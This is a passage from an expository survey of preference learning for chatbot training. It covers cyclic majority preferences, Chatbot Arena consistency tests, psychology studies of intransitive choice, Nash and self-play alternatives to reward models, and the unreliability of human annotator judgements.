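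The theorem has two versions, which assume different distributions of rankings. In both, each rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simpler version, every ranking is equally likely. Raters would then have no tendency to agree, and a correct answer and a string of nonsense would be equally popular. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic and use it as a starting point.

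The other version uses the Luce model, which lets some responses be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those left in the same way, until all are ranked. If A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, a rater puts A above B 75 per cent of the time. The theorem requires all the weights to stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are.

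The result depends largely on that requirement, because when hundreds of responses fall within a limited range of quality, many will be nearly equal. Three nearly equal responses can form a cycle almost as easily as three ranked at random. The theorem guarantees at least one cycle, but it may be among responses so similar that ranking them wrongly matters little. However, Liu and colleagues also prove, under the same assumptions, that the chance of some response beating all the others falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

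A more basic difficulty in reading the theorem as a limit on reward models is that, in the Luce model, one score per response would perfectly match every preference frequency across the whole population of raters. The chance that a rater puts A above B in this model is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores, as Fang and colleagues note of the same ranking model. The cycles appear because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from the population's. With the responses fixed and their weights unequal, a large enough panel would almost never produce a cycle. This is also why the constants in the Luce version depend on the number of raters. In the version with random rankings they don't, because the population is evenly split on every pair and so has no majority for a larger panel to reflect.

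So the theorem describes well what happens when a few people judge many similar responses, which is realistic for how chatbot data is collected. It doesn't show that the public as a whole has cyclic preferences about chatbot answers. People would have to divide into camps as Ana, Ben and Cleo do, and only data can show whether that happens.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Xing applied the loop test to 57,477 of these contests between 64 language models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31 per cent of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left one connected set of 32 models, with 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The 32 scores have 31 independent gaps, so the 74 pairs contain 43 independent loops.

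Xing then split the log odds into the part that least-squares scores reproduce and the part left over. The cyclic share is the leftover part as a percentage of the total, measured in squared log odds weighted by the number of votes. It is 100 per cent for the three people above and about 31 per cent for the example in which B overtakes A. In the Chatbot Arena votes it was 4.2 per cent.

Some of the cyclic share is noise, since a limited number of votes never gives loops that sum to exactly zero. To estimate the noise, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, in which the true cyclic share is zero. The simulated share averaged 2.5 per cent and was rarely as large as the share in the real votes (p = 0.008), so no single score per chatbot fits these votes.

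The misfit is small, though. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. For comparison, a forecast of 50 per cent loses about 0.0012 bits when the true probability is 52 per cent. A leaderboard that ranks chatbots by one score therefore loses very little accuracy on average, though its errors on a few pairs could be larger.

The result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100. But it weakens to p = 0.06 when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side, and it disappears when Xing also includes pairs with few votes. The excess of cycles looked largest for coding prompts (8.1 per cent against 4.5 expected from noise) and was absent for mathematics, but there were too few votes to be confident about either. Xing expected such a pattern if limited attention causes the cycles, because code is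 hard to judge.

Pooling different prompts and voters is at least as plausible an explanation. Suppose half the votes on three chatbots come from programmers, for whom A scores 2 and B and C score 0. The other half come from writers, for whom A and B score 2 and C scores 0. Each group's votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Together, the two groups prefer A to B 69 per cent of the time, B to C 69 per cent and A to C 88 per cent. Scores that matched the first two figures would predict 83 per cent for the third, so the pooled votes fail the loop test. Xing accepts that pooling could have produced the result, and adds that the website did not pair the models at random.

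Chatbot Arena also compares chatbots across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores different responses to the same prompt. The measurement is therefore weak evidence of how large the cyclic share is among comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

### Several orderings behind one set of choices

If pooling is the cause, it should be possible to separate the choices into groups that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried this with human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when it can't save everyone. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, which divided the answers into three groups. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 per cent,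 favoured people such as doctors and executives, even at the expense of children. The last 15 per cent had no clear interpretation. A single set of scores would mostly reflect the largest group and hide its disagreement with the second. Chawla and colleagues caution that they have no independent check that the groups are real.

They found stronger evidence of misfit in the choices of language models, which developers now often use as judges in place of people. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly every case, the choices were too inconsistent for any single set of scores to fit, whatever curve turned the scores into probabilities. For example, when choosing whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the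 athlete. The inconsistency remained when they kept the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed.

Two of the tasks had correct answers, so some of these inconsistencies can't reflect differences in values. When asked which of two cities has more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as though it switched between rankings. In two of these rankings, Denver came third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, but in the most common one it came 41st. A mixture of rankings could describe either a judge that is confused about particular facts or one that combines several moral outlooks. A developer would want to correct the confusion but perhaps preserve the mix of outlooks.

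### Can one person have cyclic preferences?

Everyone in the examples so far has a consistent ranking. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether individual people do.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a reasonable-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer chooses the applicant with the higher intelligence test score but, because the test is unreliable, chooses the more experienced applicant when the scores differ by 3 points or less. Suppose X scores 120 and has six years of experience, Y scores 122 and has four, and Z scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience, but Z to X on intelligence. A rater could produce the same kind of cycle by choosing the more accurate of two answers, or the clearer one when they seem about equally accurate.

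To see whether people behave like this, Tversky designed five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the odds as a black sector on a wheel, which made small differences in probability harder to see than small differences in payoff. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed likely to produce cycles, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and Tversky's test found the violation of transitivity statistically significant for five of those six.

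If the gambles are labelled *a* to *e*, the first student, for example, preferred *a* to *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* to *c* 85 per cent, *c* to *d* 80 per cent and *d* to *e* 85 per cent, yet chose *e* over *a* 85 per cent of the time. Another student explained that they chose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, because the odds were similar, and between distant gambles by odds. Asked whether this could lead to inconsistent preferences, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

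Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that one person at different times can resemble several people. They imagine a university adviser who always meets a student at the closer of the places on offer. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so from closest to farthest she ranks three meeting places ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Over many meetings, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form the same cycle as those of Ana, Ben and Cleo, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

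Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person always follows some consistent ranking, even if they switch between rankings, the percentages of the time they make each of these three choices can't add up to more than 200. The adviser's total is exactly 200, so she passes. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and C over A 30 per cent of the time, would total 210 and fail.

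By the same reasoning, the total for a loop of five gambles can't exceed 400. The total for Tversky's first student is 410, close enough to the limit that chance could explain the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight students, they found a significant violation for only one. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated payoffs and two further sets of gambles. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices showed a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same person. In simulations, their test caught about 77 per cent of randomly chosen violations, so the low count isn't simply due to a weak test.

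But passing the test doesn't prove that a person is consistent. The first student may well have used the cyclic rule that the other student described, with enough variation to stay near the limit. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the approach also assumes people draw at random from a mixture of preferences for each choice. The adviser has a reason to switch rankings from day to day, but it's less clear why somebody choosing between similar gambles in one sitting would.

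Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *Risky Decision Making* cites three sets of studies, including that of Regenwetter and colleagues, that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications and find that many people's majority choices form predictable cycles. Such cycles are compatible with the adviser's kind of switching, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as evidence.

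Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give perhaps the best evidence that an individual's preferences can really form a cycle. They designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. For example, if A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, all three pay $5 on average. But A pays more than B in five cases out of nine, as does B against C, and C against A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, without being careless or changing their mind. Butler and Pogrebna report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice with lotteries like these, even after allowing for explanations based on consistent but variable preferences. Because they designed the lotteries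 to produce cycles, their result doesn't show how common cyclic preferences are when people compare chatbot answers.

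## Can a system learn preferences without a single score?

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them, but a model can still predict the result of each comparison separately. A developer can then train the policy to win comparisons rather than earn a high score. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a new direction in theoretical work. This approach drops the formula that ties choices to scores and treats training as a game between two policies, in which each policy wins by producing the response that people prefer.

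### Predicting the winner directly

A reward model scores one response at a time, while a general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, then training it further on human choices. The loss is the same as for a reward model, but the network outputs the probability directly instead of deriving it from the difference between two scores.

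Such a model can learn the cycle that Ana, Ben and Cleo's rankings produce, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The only fixed requirement is that the chances of A beating B and of B beating A add up to 100 per cent.

When no set of scores fits people's preferences, a reward model's ranking can depend on how often each pair appears in the data. A model that predicts comparisons directly also avoids this problem if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough network. With limited data, its predictions are still better for the kinds of pairs that people compared most. A model that predicts people's answers well doesn't necessarily capture what they value.

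### A policy that no other policy beats

The next step is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′, the aim is to find the π that maximises

the lowest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all opponents π′

If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and a theorem von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that one exists. The policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

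For the cycle of Ana, Ben and Cleo, call the probabilities of the three responses a, b and c. An opponent that always answers A wins with probability

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6

An opponent that always answers B wins with probability 1/2 + (c − a)/6, and one that always answers C wins with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/6. All three win probabilities stay at or below one half only if b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. So a, b and c must be equal, and the policy gives each response a third of the time. An opponent that mixes its answers can't win more than half the time either.

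This solution treats the three people equally, but none of them consistently gets what they want. Each gets their favourite a third of the time and their last choice a third of the time. Always answering A would give Ana her favourite and Ben his last choice every time.

A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison scores all three responses the same, so an equal mix scores as well as any other. The methods differ once the groups are unequal. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the responses as Ana does, 30 per cent as Ben does and 30 per cent as Cleo does. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The reward model now ranks A first, so a policy that maximises its score always answers A, although 60 per cent of people prefer C to A. The game's solution gives A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent.

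Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the game is less sensitive to small changes in the population. If the sizes of the groups change slightly, the mix also changes slightly, but a reward-maximising policy can switch from one response to another. In practice the difference is smaller, because the usual KL penalty also makes a policy trained on a reward model spread its probability over several responses.

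### When the solution settles on one response

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties and the KL penalty is close to zero, the solution is a single response when one response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise, the solution mixes at least three responses. A cycle among weaker responses doesn't affect the solution, because it gives them no probability. Even a response in the leading cycle can get no probability. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle but the solution uses only three.

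In the earlier case where 60 per cent of people prefer A to each of its rivals but a reward model ranks B first, the game's solution is to always choose A. Whether that is an improvement again depends on why people's choices split that way.

Liu and colleagues argue that mixing responses protects minority opinions. In their theorems, an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, so the solution nearly always mixes them. But this result, like their theorem about cycles, applies to fixed panels of raters. Under the Luce model, a preference model that had learned the whole population's frequencies would lead to a policy that always gives the response with the highest weight.

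### Giving each group its share

With only two responses, the game doesn't protect the minority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if people split 51 to 49, the solution always gives the majority's choice, just as a reward-maximising policy does. They would rather give each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons put a ceiling on the share of people who rank a response first. If only 40 per cent of people prefer A to C, at most 40 per cent can rank A first, because everyone who ranks A first prefers it to C. The ceiling for a response is therefore its lowest share against any rival. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to its ceiling. For the groups of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the ceilings are 40, 30 and 30, so the policy matches the group sizes exactly, whereas the game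 gave 40, 20 and 40. Usually the ceilings add up to more than 100 per cent and the match is only approximate, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

Guaranteeing each group a share of the recommendations conflicts with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always pick a response that beats every other and also guarantee each group some fixed fraction of its share. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the film that a reward-maximising policy recommended to a random one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the game and 60 per cent for the proportional rule. But the proportional rule gave every film a share of recommendations at least 49 per cent as large as its share of first choices, while the other two never recommended some people's favourites.

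The differences were smaller when they fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 to simulate groups with different tastes. For preferences about style, the proportional method guaranteed each group 50 per cent of its share, compared with 38 per cent for direct preference optimisation. It won 84.0 per cent of comparisons with the original model, while direct preference optimisation won 84.8 per cent. For preferences about level of expertise, the guarantees were 14 per cent for the proportional method and 13 per cent for direct preference optimisation.

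Giving answers in proportion to how many raters prefer them makes sense for films and other matters of taste. But if one rater in ten believed a wrong answer to a factual question, a chatbot following this rule would give that answer one time in ten.

### Choosing an opponent

Training a policy against itself is the obvious way to find the game's solution, but it may never settle when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each, with majorities of two to one as before. C wins 54 per cent of comparisons with the policy's own responses, so training makes C more common. This gives an advantage to B, which beats C, and then to A, which beats B. The average policy over training can approach the equal mix while the current policy keeps circling it, but using that average would mean storing many past versions of a large language model.

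Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. The current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy: it multiplies their probabilities for each response, after raising each to a power that sets its weight, and rescales the results. The preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins, and training raises or lowers the probability of that response according to

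chance of winning − 1/2 − τ × ln(π(response)/π_ref(response))

where τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the response has a 70 per cent chance of winning, is twice as likely as under the reference policy, and τ is 0.1, the result is 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13, so the response becomes more likely.

They prove that the current policy itself then approaches the solution of the game with the penalty. After T updates, the KL divergence between the two is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so halving the penalty quadruples the number of updates needed for the same bound. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set each response's probability directly, which a neural network doesn't allow.

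*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the blend as a compromise. Self-play may make a policy more robust and less dependent on the policy that generated the data, but staying near that data may also have benefits. The blend worked best in a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. With a weight of one-eighth on the reference policy, it beat a policy trained on a reward model in 59.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 48.9 per cent for pure self-play and 14.8 per cent for training only against the reference policy.

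Munos and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. They also used the same settings for every version of the game instead of tuning each one.

### One player is enough

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the average of a single policy's versions over training approaches the solution. No separate opponent is needed because the game is symmetric, so two players that start out identical and follow the same rule stay identical. In their method, self-play preference optimisation, the policy produces several trajectories, a person or a preference model compares them, and each trajectory's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

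This reward changes as the policy does. In the example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. Against an equal mix of the three, B wins 59 per cent of the time and A wins 57 per cent, so training at first favours B. As C becomes rare, B's wins over C add less to its overall win rate and A overtakes it. The policy ends up always giving A, whereas with a fixed reward model it would have settled on B.

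In practice, Swamy and colleagues compare each new trajectory with 10 to 100 recent ones, divide the resulting reward equally among its steps, and train with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested this method on simulated tasks with computer-generated comparisons. Their baseline was a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons.

When three groups' preferences over three options formed a cycle, self-play found almost exactly the right mix, while the policy trained on the reward model always settled on a single option. Another experiment gave a simulated four-legged robot a circular preference, in which any finishing position loses to those slightly further round the circle. During training, the robot's finishing positions swept out full circles, as the theory predicts for the average, but the robot never settled on a fixed policy that mixed those positions.

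Self-play also did well when the preferences had no cycles. When the computer always chose the trajectory with the higher true reward, self-play matched or beat the reward model. When some answers were wrong at random, self-play did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out errors. On a task that limited the reward in the last quarter of a run, self-play succeeded more consistently than the reward model. However, the reward model in that test scored each step separately, so the result may show only the limits of a Markov reward.

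### Representing a cycle with arrows

A network that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair. Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper design in 2025, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe and extend. The network reads each response once and turns it into a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. The log odds that A beats B are then

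length of A × length of B × sin(angle from A to B)

Three arrows A, B and C, each of length 1 and spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time.

Now add a response that beats all three. Its arrow would need the other three within the half-circle to one side of it, but they point in every direction, so there is nowhere to put it. Longer vectors, which amount to arrows on several surfaces, can solve this. Huang and colleagues prove that they still fail for some placements of the arrows, and argue that it is easier to give the model an ordinary score as well:

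log odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + (result from the vectors)

The first part is transitive, and the second can represent what is left over. In the example where a reward model ranks B above A, the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The least-squares scores account for −0.27, 1.07 and 1.33 of these, respectively. That leaves a perfect cycle, with log odds of 0.67 each for A over B, B over C and C over A.

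Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same roughly 80,000 comparisons and tested them on two benchmarks that measure how often a model picks the better answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, using the better of two vector sizes.

| Benchmark and size of model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only | Scores and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion parameters | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
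| RewardBench 2, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, 8 billion parameters | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |

Vectors alone gained at most 1.2 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and the combination gained between 0.9 and 2.4.

### What developers give up without scores

A preference model needs a second response for comparison, whereas a reward model can score a single response. Swamy and colleagues list this as a drawback for language models, because the policy must generate at least two responses to every prompt. Their store of recent trajectories doesn't remove this requirement, since responses to different prompts aren't comparable.

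Developers also often generate many responses and keep the best. With 100 candidates, a reward model runs 100 times, while a network that reads pairs has 4,950 pairs to evaluate. Representing each response as a vector brings the number of runs back to 100, but the vectors still don't determine which candidate is best when the comparisons form a cycle.

Kim and colleagues prove that ranking the candidates by average win rate gives the same order as Bradley–Terry scores, so this ranking brings back the problem that the preference model was meant to solve. The order also depends on which candidates are present. In the example where B beats C by 88 to 12, B ranks first, but removing C puts A first.

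### Do the gains come from representing cycles?

To test how the preference model affects a chatbot, Huang and colleagues changed only that model and kept the training method the same. In each of three rounds, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters wrote five responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that the preference model predicted would win more than half their comparisons with the others. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the final chatbot won against a fixed competitor, as judged by GPT models. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

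| Benchmark and size of preference model | Before training | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only | Scores and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 2 billion | 33.1 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8 billion | 33.1 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 2 billion | 29.9 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 8 billion | 29.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 |

Bradley–Terry, which can't represent cyclic preferences, already produced most of the improvement. Adding vectors to the scores contributed another 2.7 to 2.9 points with the small preference model, but less than 1 point with the large one.

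Even that extra gain may have little to do with cycles. Huang and colleagues got their best final results on these two benchmarks, up to 44.8 per cent on AlpacaEval and 46.8 on Arena-Hard, by changing the weights of the scores and vectors during training. In the first round, their formula doubles the weight of the scores and gives the vectors none. By the third, the vectors still have only 42 per cent of their normal weight. They describe this as learning general quality before finer points of style. When they reversed the schedule and began with the vectors alone, the chatbot trained with the large preference model won 38.7 per cent on AlpacaEval, less than the one trained with Bradley–Terry.

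In a model that Huang and colleagues checked, the vectors probably carried some ordinary information about quality as well as cycles. A clean split requires the vectors to average to zero across responses, and they didn't. Small design choices also mattered almost as much as the split itself. In one version of the large model, letting the vectors vary in length raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, while the largest gain over Bradley–Terry at that size was 0.9 points.

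Much of the improvement more likely comes from fresh comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found that a policy did consistently worse if they stopped updating its reward model partway through training. They also note that a reward model retrained often enough on the policy's latest behaviour may come close to self-play. The choice of opponent also matters. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, changing only the opponent raised the win rate against the reward-trained policy from 15 to 60 per cent.

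Representing cycles helps most clearly on data that researchers designed to contain them, such as the three-option task of Swamy and colleagues. Huang and colleagues built a similar test from real chatbot responses. They compared each pair on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every quality. The model with scores and vectors learned these preferences almost perfectly, while one with a single vector per response couldn't learn the cycle. The benefit may be much smaller for ordinary comparisons, since the cyclic share of the Chatbot Arena votes was small.

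## How consistent are human judgements?

Reward models and models that directly predict comparisons learn from the same human answers, so both depend on what those answers mean. Some inconsistency is useful, because reward models use it to infer how much better one response is than the other. Problems arise when an answer depends on something other than the two responses, such as the wording of the question, or when people answer the same question for different reasons.

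### One person, asked twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets of ratings for people who had judged nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores by the same person as conflicting if they differed by 15 points or more. They found conflicts in 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms.

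Both figures are uncertain. When the researchers used about 44,000 similar pairs from PRISM, the share rose to 55 per cent. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because it covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

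In one extreme case, a person in PRISM gave the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's offer to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which somebody had given conflicting scores to an identical prompt and response. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, or answers from people with no real opinion, because they saw no plausible basis for a preference about, say, a greeting. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases suggested careless reading, and one suggested a real but unsettled view.

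The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. They also inferred the categories from the content, without asking the annotators.

Ratings can drift in ways that comparisons don't. For example, someone may give higher scores on a good day but still prefer the same response.

### The same comparison three days later

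In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of cases. The rate was 74 per cent (34 of 46) when they had first called the response "much better" and 59 per cent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

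To see what such a rate means, suppose that a person picks one response with probability p on each occasion, independently. The two choices then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68 per cent when p is 0.8. These people therefore behaved roughly as if they favoured one response four times out of five, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. The same calculation gives about 85 per cent for "much better" and 71 per cent for "slightly better". This fits the Bradley–Terry model, but with so few comparisons, chance alone could explain the difference between the two groups. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

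The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" choices and it predicted 73 per cent of them correctly. People agreed with their own earlier choices about as often, so a higher score might not mean a better model.

### How the question changes the answer

Psychologists have found several ways the form of a question affects the answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues review this work. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they value each separately.

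In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked ratings of chatbot responses, on a scale from 1 to 7, against independently collected direct comparisons of the same responses. The two disagreed in 59 per cent of 500 comparisons, but most of these disagreements involved a tie.

| What the ratings and the direct comparison showed | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both favoured the same response | 27.3% |
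| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| The comparison tied, but one rating was higher | 17.5% |
| They favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

Only the last row shows outright reversals. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of these reversals may reflect differences between people, because Bansal and colleagues didn't require the same person to give both answers.

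Whether people rated or compared responses also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1 per cent of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2 per cent. When people rated the responses instead, the system trained on ratings came out slightly ahead.

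Human judgements also depend on wording. In a classic example of a framing effect, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 per cent mortality rate. Two prompts in PluriHarms ask how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safe limits, one by overriding its boron controls and the other by "manipulating boron levels". One annotator scored the first at 100 for harm and the second at 0.

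People's choices can also depend on which option they see first. Developers can cancel this effect by showing each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Ties made up 47 per cent of GPT-3.5's comparisons, against 31 per cent of those made by people.

### A third option

Adding a third option can change how often people choose one of the original two over the other. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population in which half the people like dogs and half like cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still pick "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". People now choose "dog" twice as often as "cat", although their preferences haven't changed.

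The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options can't reproduce this. It assumes that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, and so are "cat" and "feline", the model gives each word a third of the choices when all three are offered.

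Fitted scores can favour a minority's preference when developers ask people to pick the best of several responses. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer detailed answers in the style of GPT-4, and 30 per cent prefer short ones in the style of GPT-3.5. If people choose between one response of each style, the detailed one gets 70 per cent of the choices. But if they choose among three detailed responses and one short one, the short one gets 30 per cent and each detailed one only about 23 per cent, so the fitted scores favour the short style. Xu and colleagues produced this kind of reversal with responses from the two models. They acknowledge that the flaw isn't pronounced when developers fit a reward model to ordinary pairwise comparisons.

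### How often do different people agree?

Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choices of three others. The two matched 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one of them was a tie. This is close to the 60 per cent they cite from earlier work, but not much higher than chance. Two people who answered at random, calling 31 per cent of pairs a tie, would match about 55 per cent of the time under the same scoring rule. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority 60.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fourth person did.

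Agreement can be low even when annotators are careful. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal that they interpret the word differently.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

People who understand a question in the same way can also care about it to very different degrees. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant. The majority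 benefits slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

To put numbers on this, suppose 60 per cent of students prefer answer A, which omits the grant, and the difference is worth 1 point to them. The other 40 per cent prefer answer B, which explains it, by 10 points. The average advantage of A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so B is better by 3.4 points on average. But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. The votes would be identical if the minority preferred B by only a tenth of a point, and in that case A would be better on average.

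Human error can restore some of the lost information. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority picks A only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks B, so A's share of all comparisons falls to 44 per cent and B wins. This works only up to a point, because nobody can pick B more than 100 per cent of the time, however much they care. If A is worth 2 extra points to the majority, they pick it 88 per cent of the time. A then wins 53 per cent of all comparisons, although B is still better by 2.8 points on average.

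*The Sign Estimator* also criticises the standard method because it can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out that when users differ, it isn't clear that the usual methods satisfy them even on average.

Averaging relies on a point meaning the same to everyone. It also gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly, whereas a vote at least counts everyone equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

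### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's family income hidden context, meaning information that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive. The annotator's identity, the day of the week and a passing mood can also be hidden context.

They prove that if people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by average win rate, whatever the hidden context. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation follows it too.

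The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two responses, but with more, the result depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C, to the grant example, which could be a worse version of either B or A.

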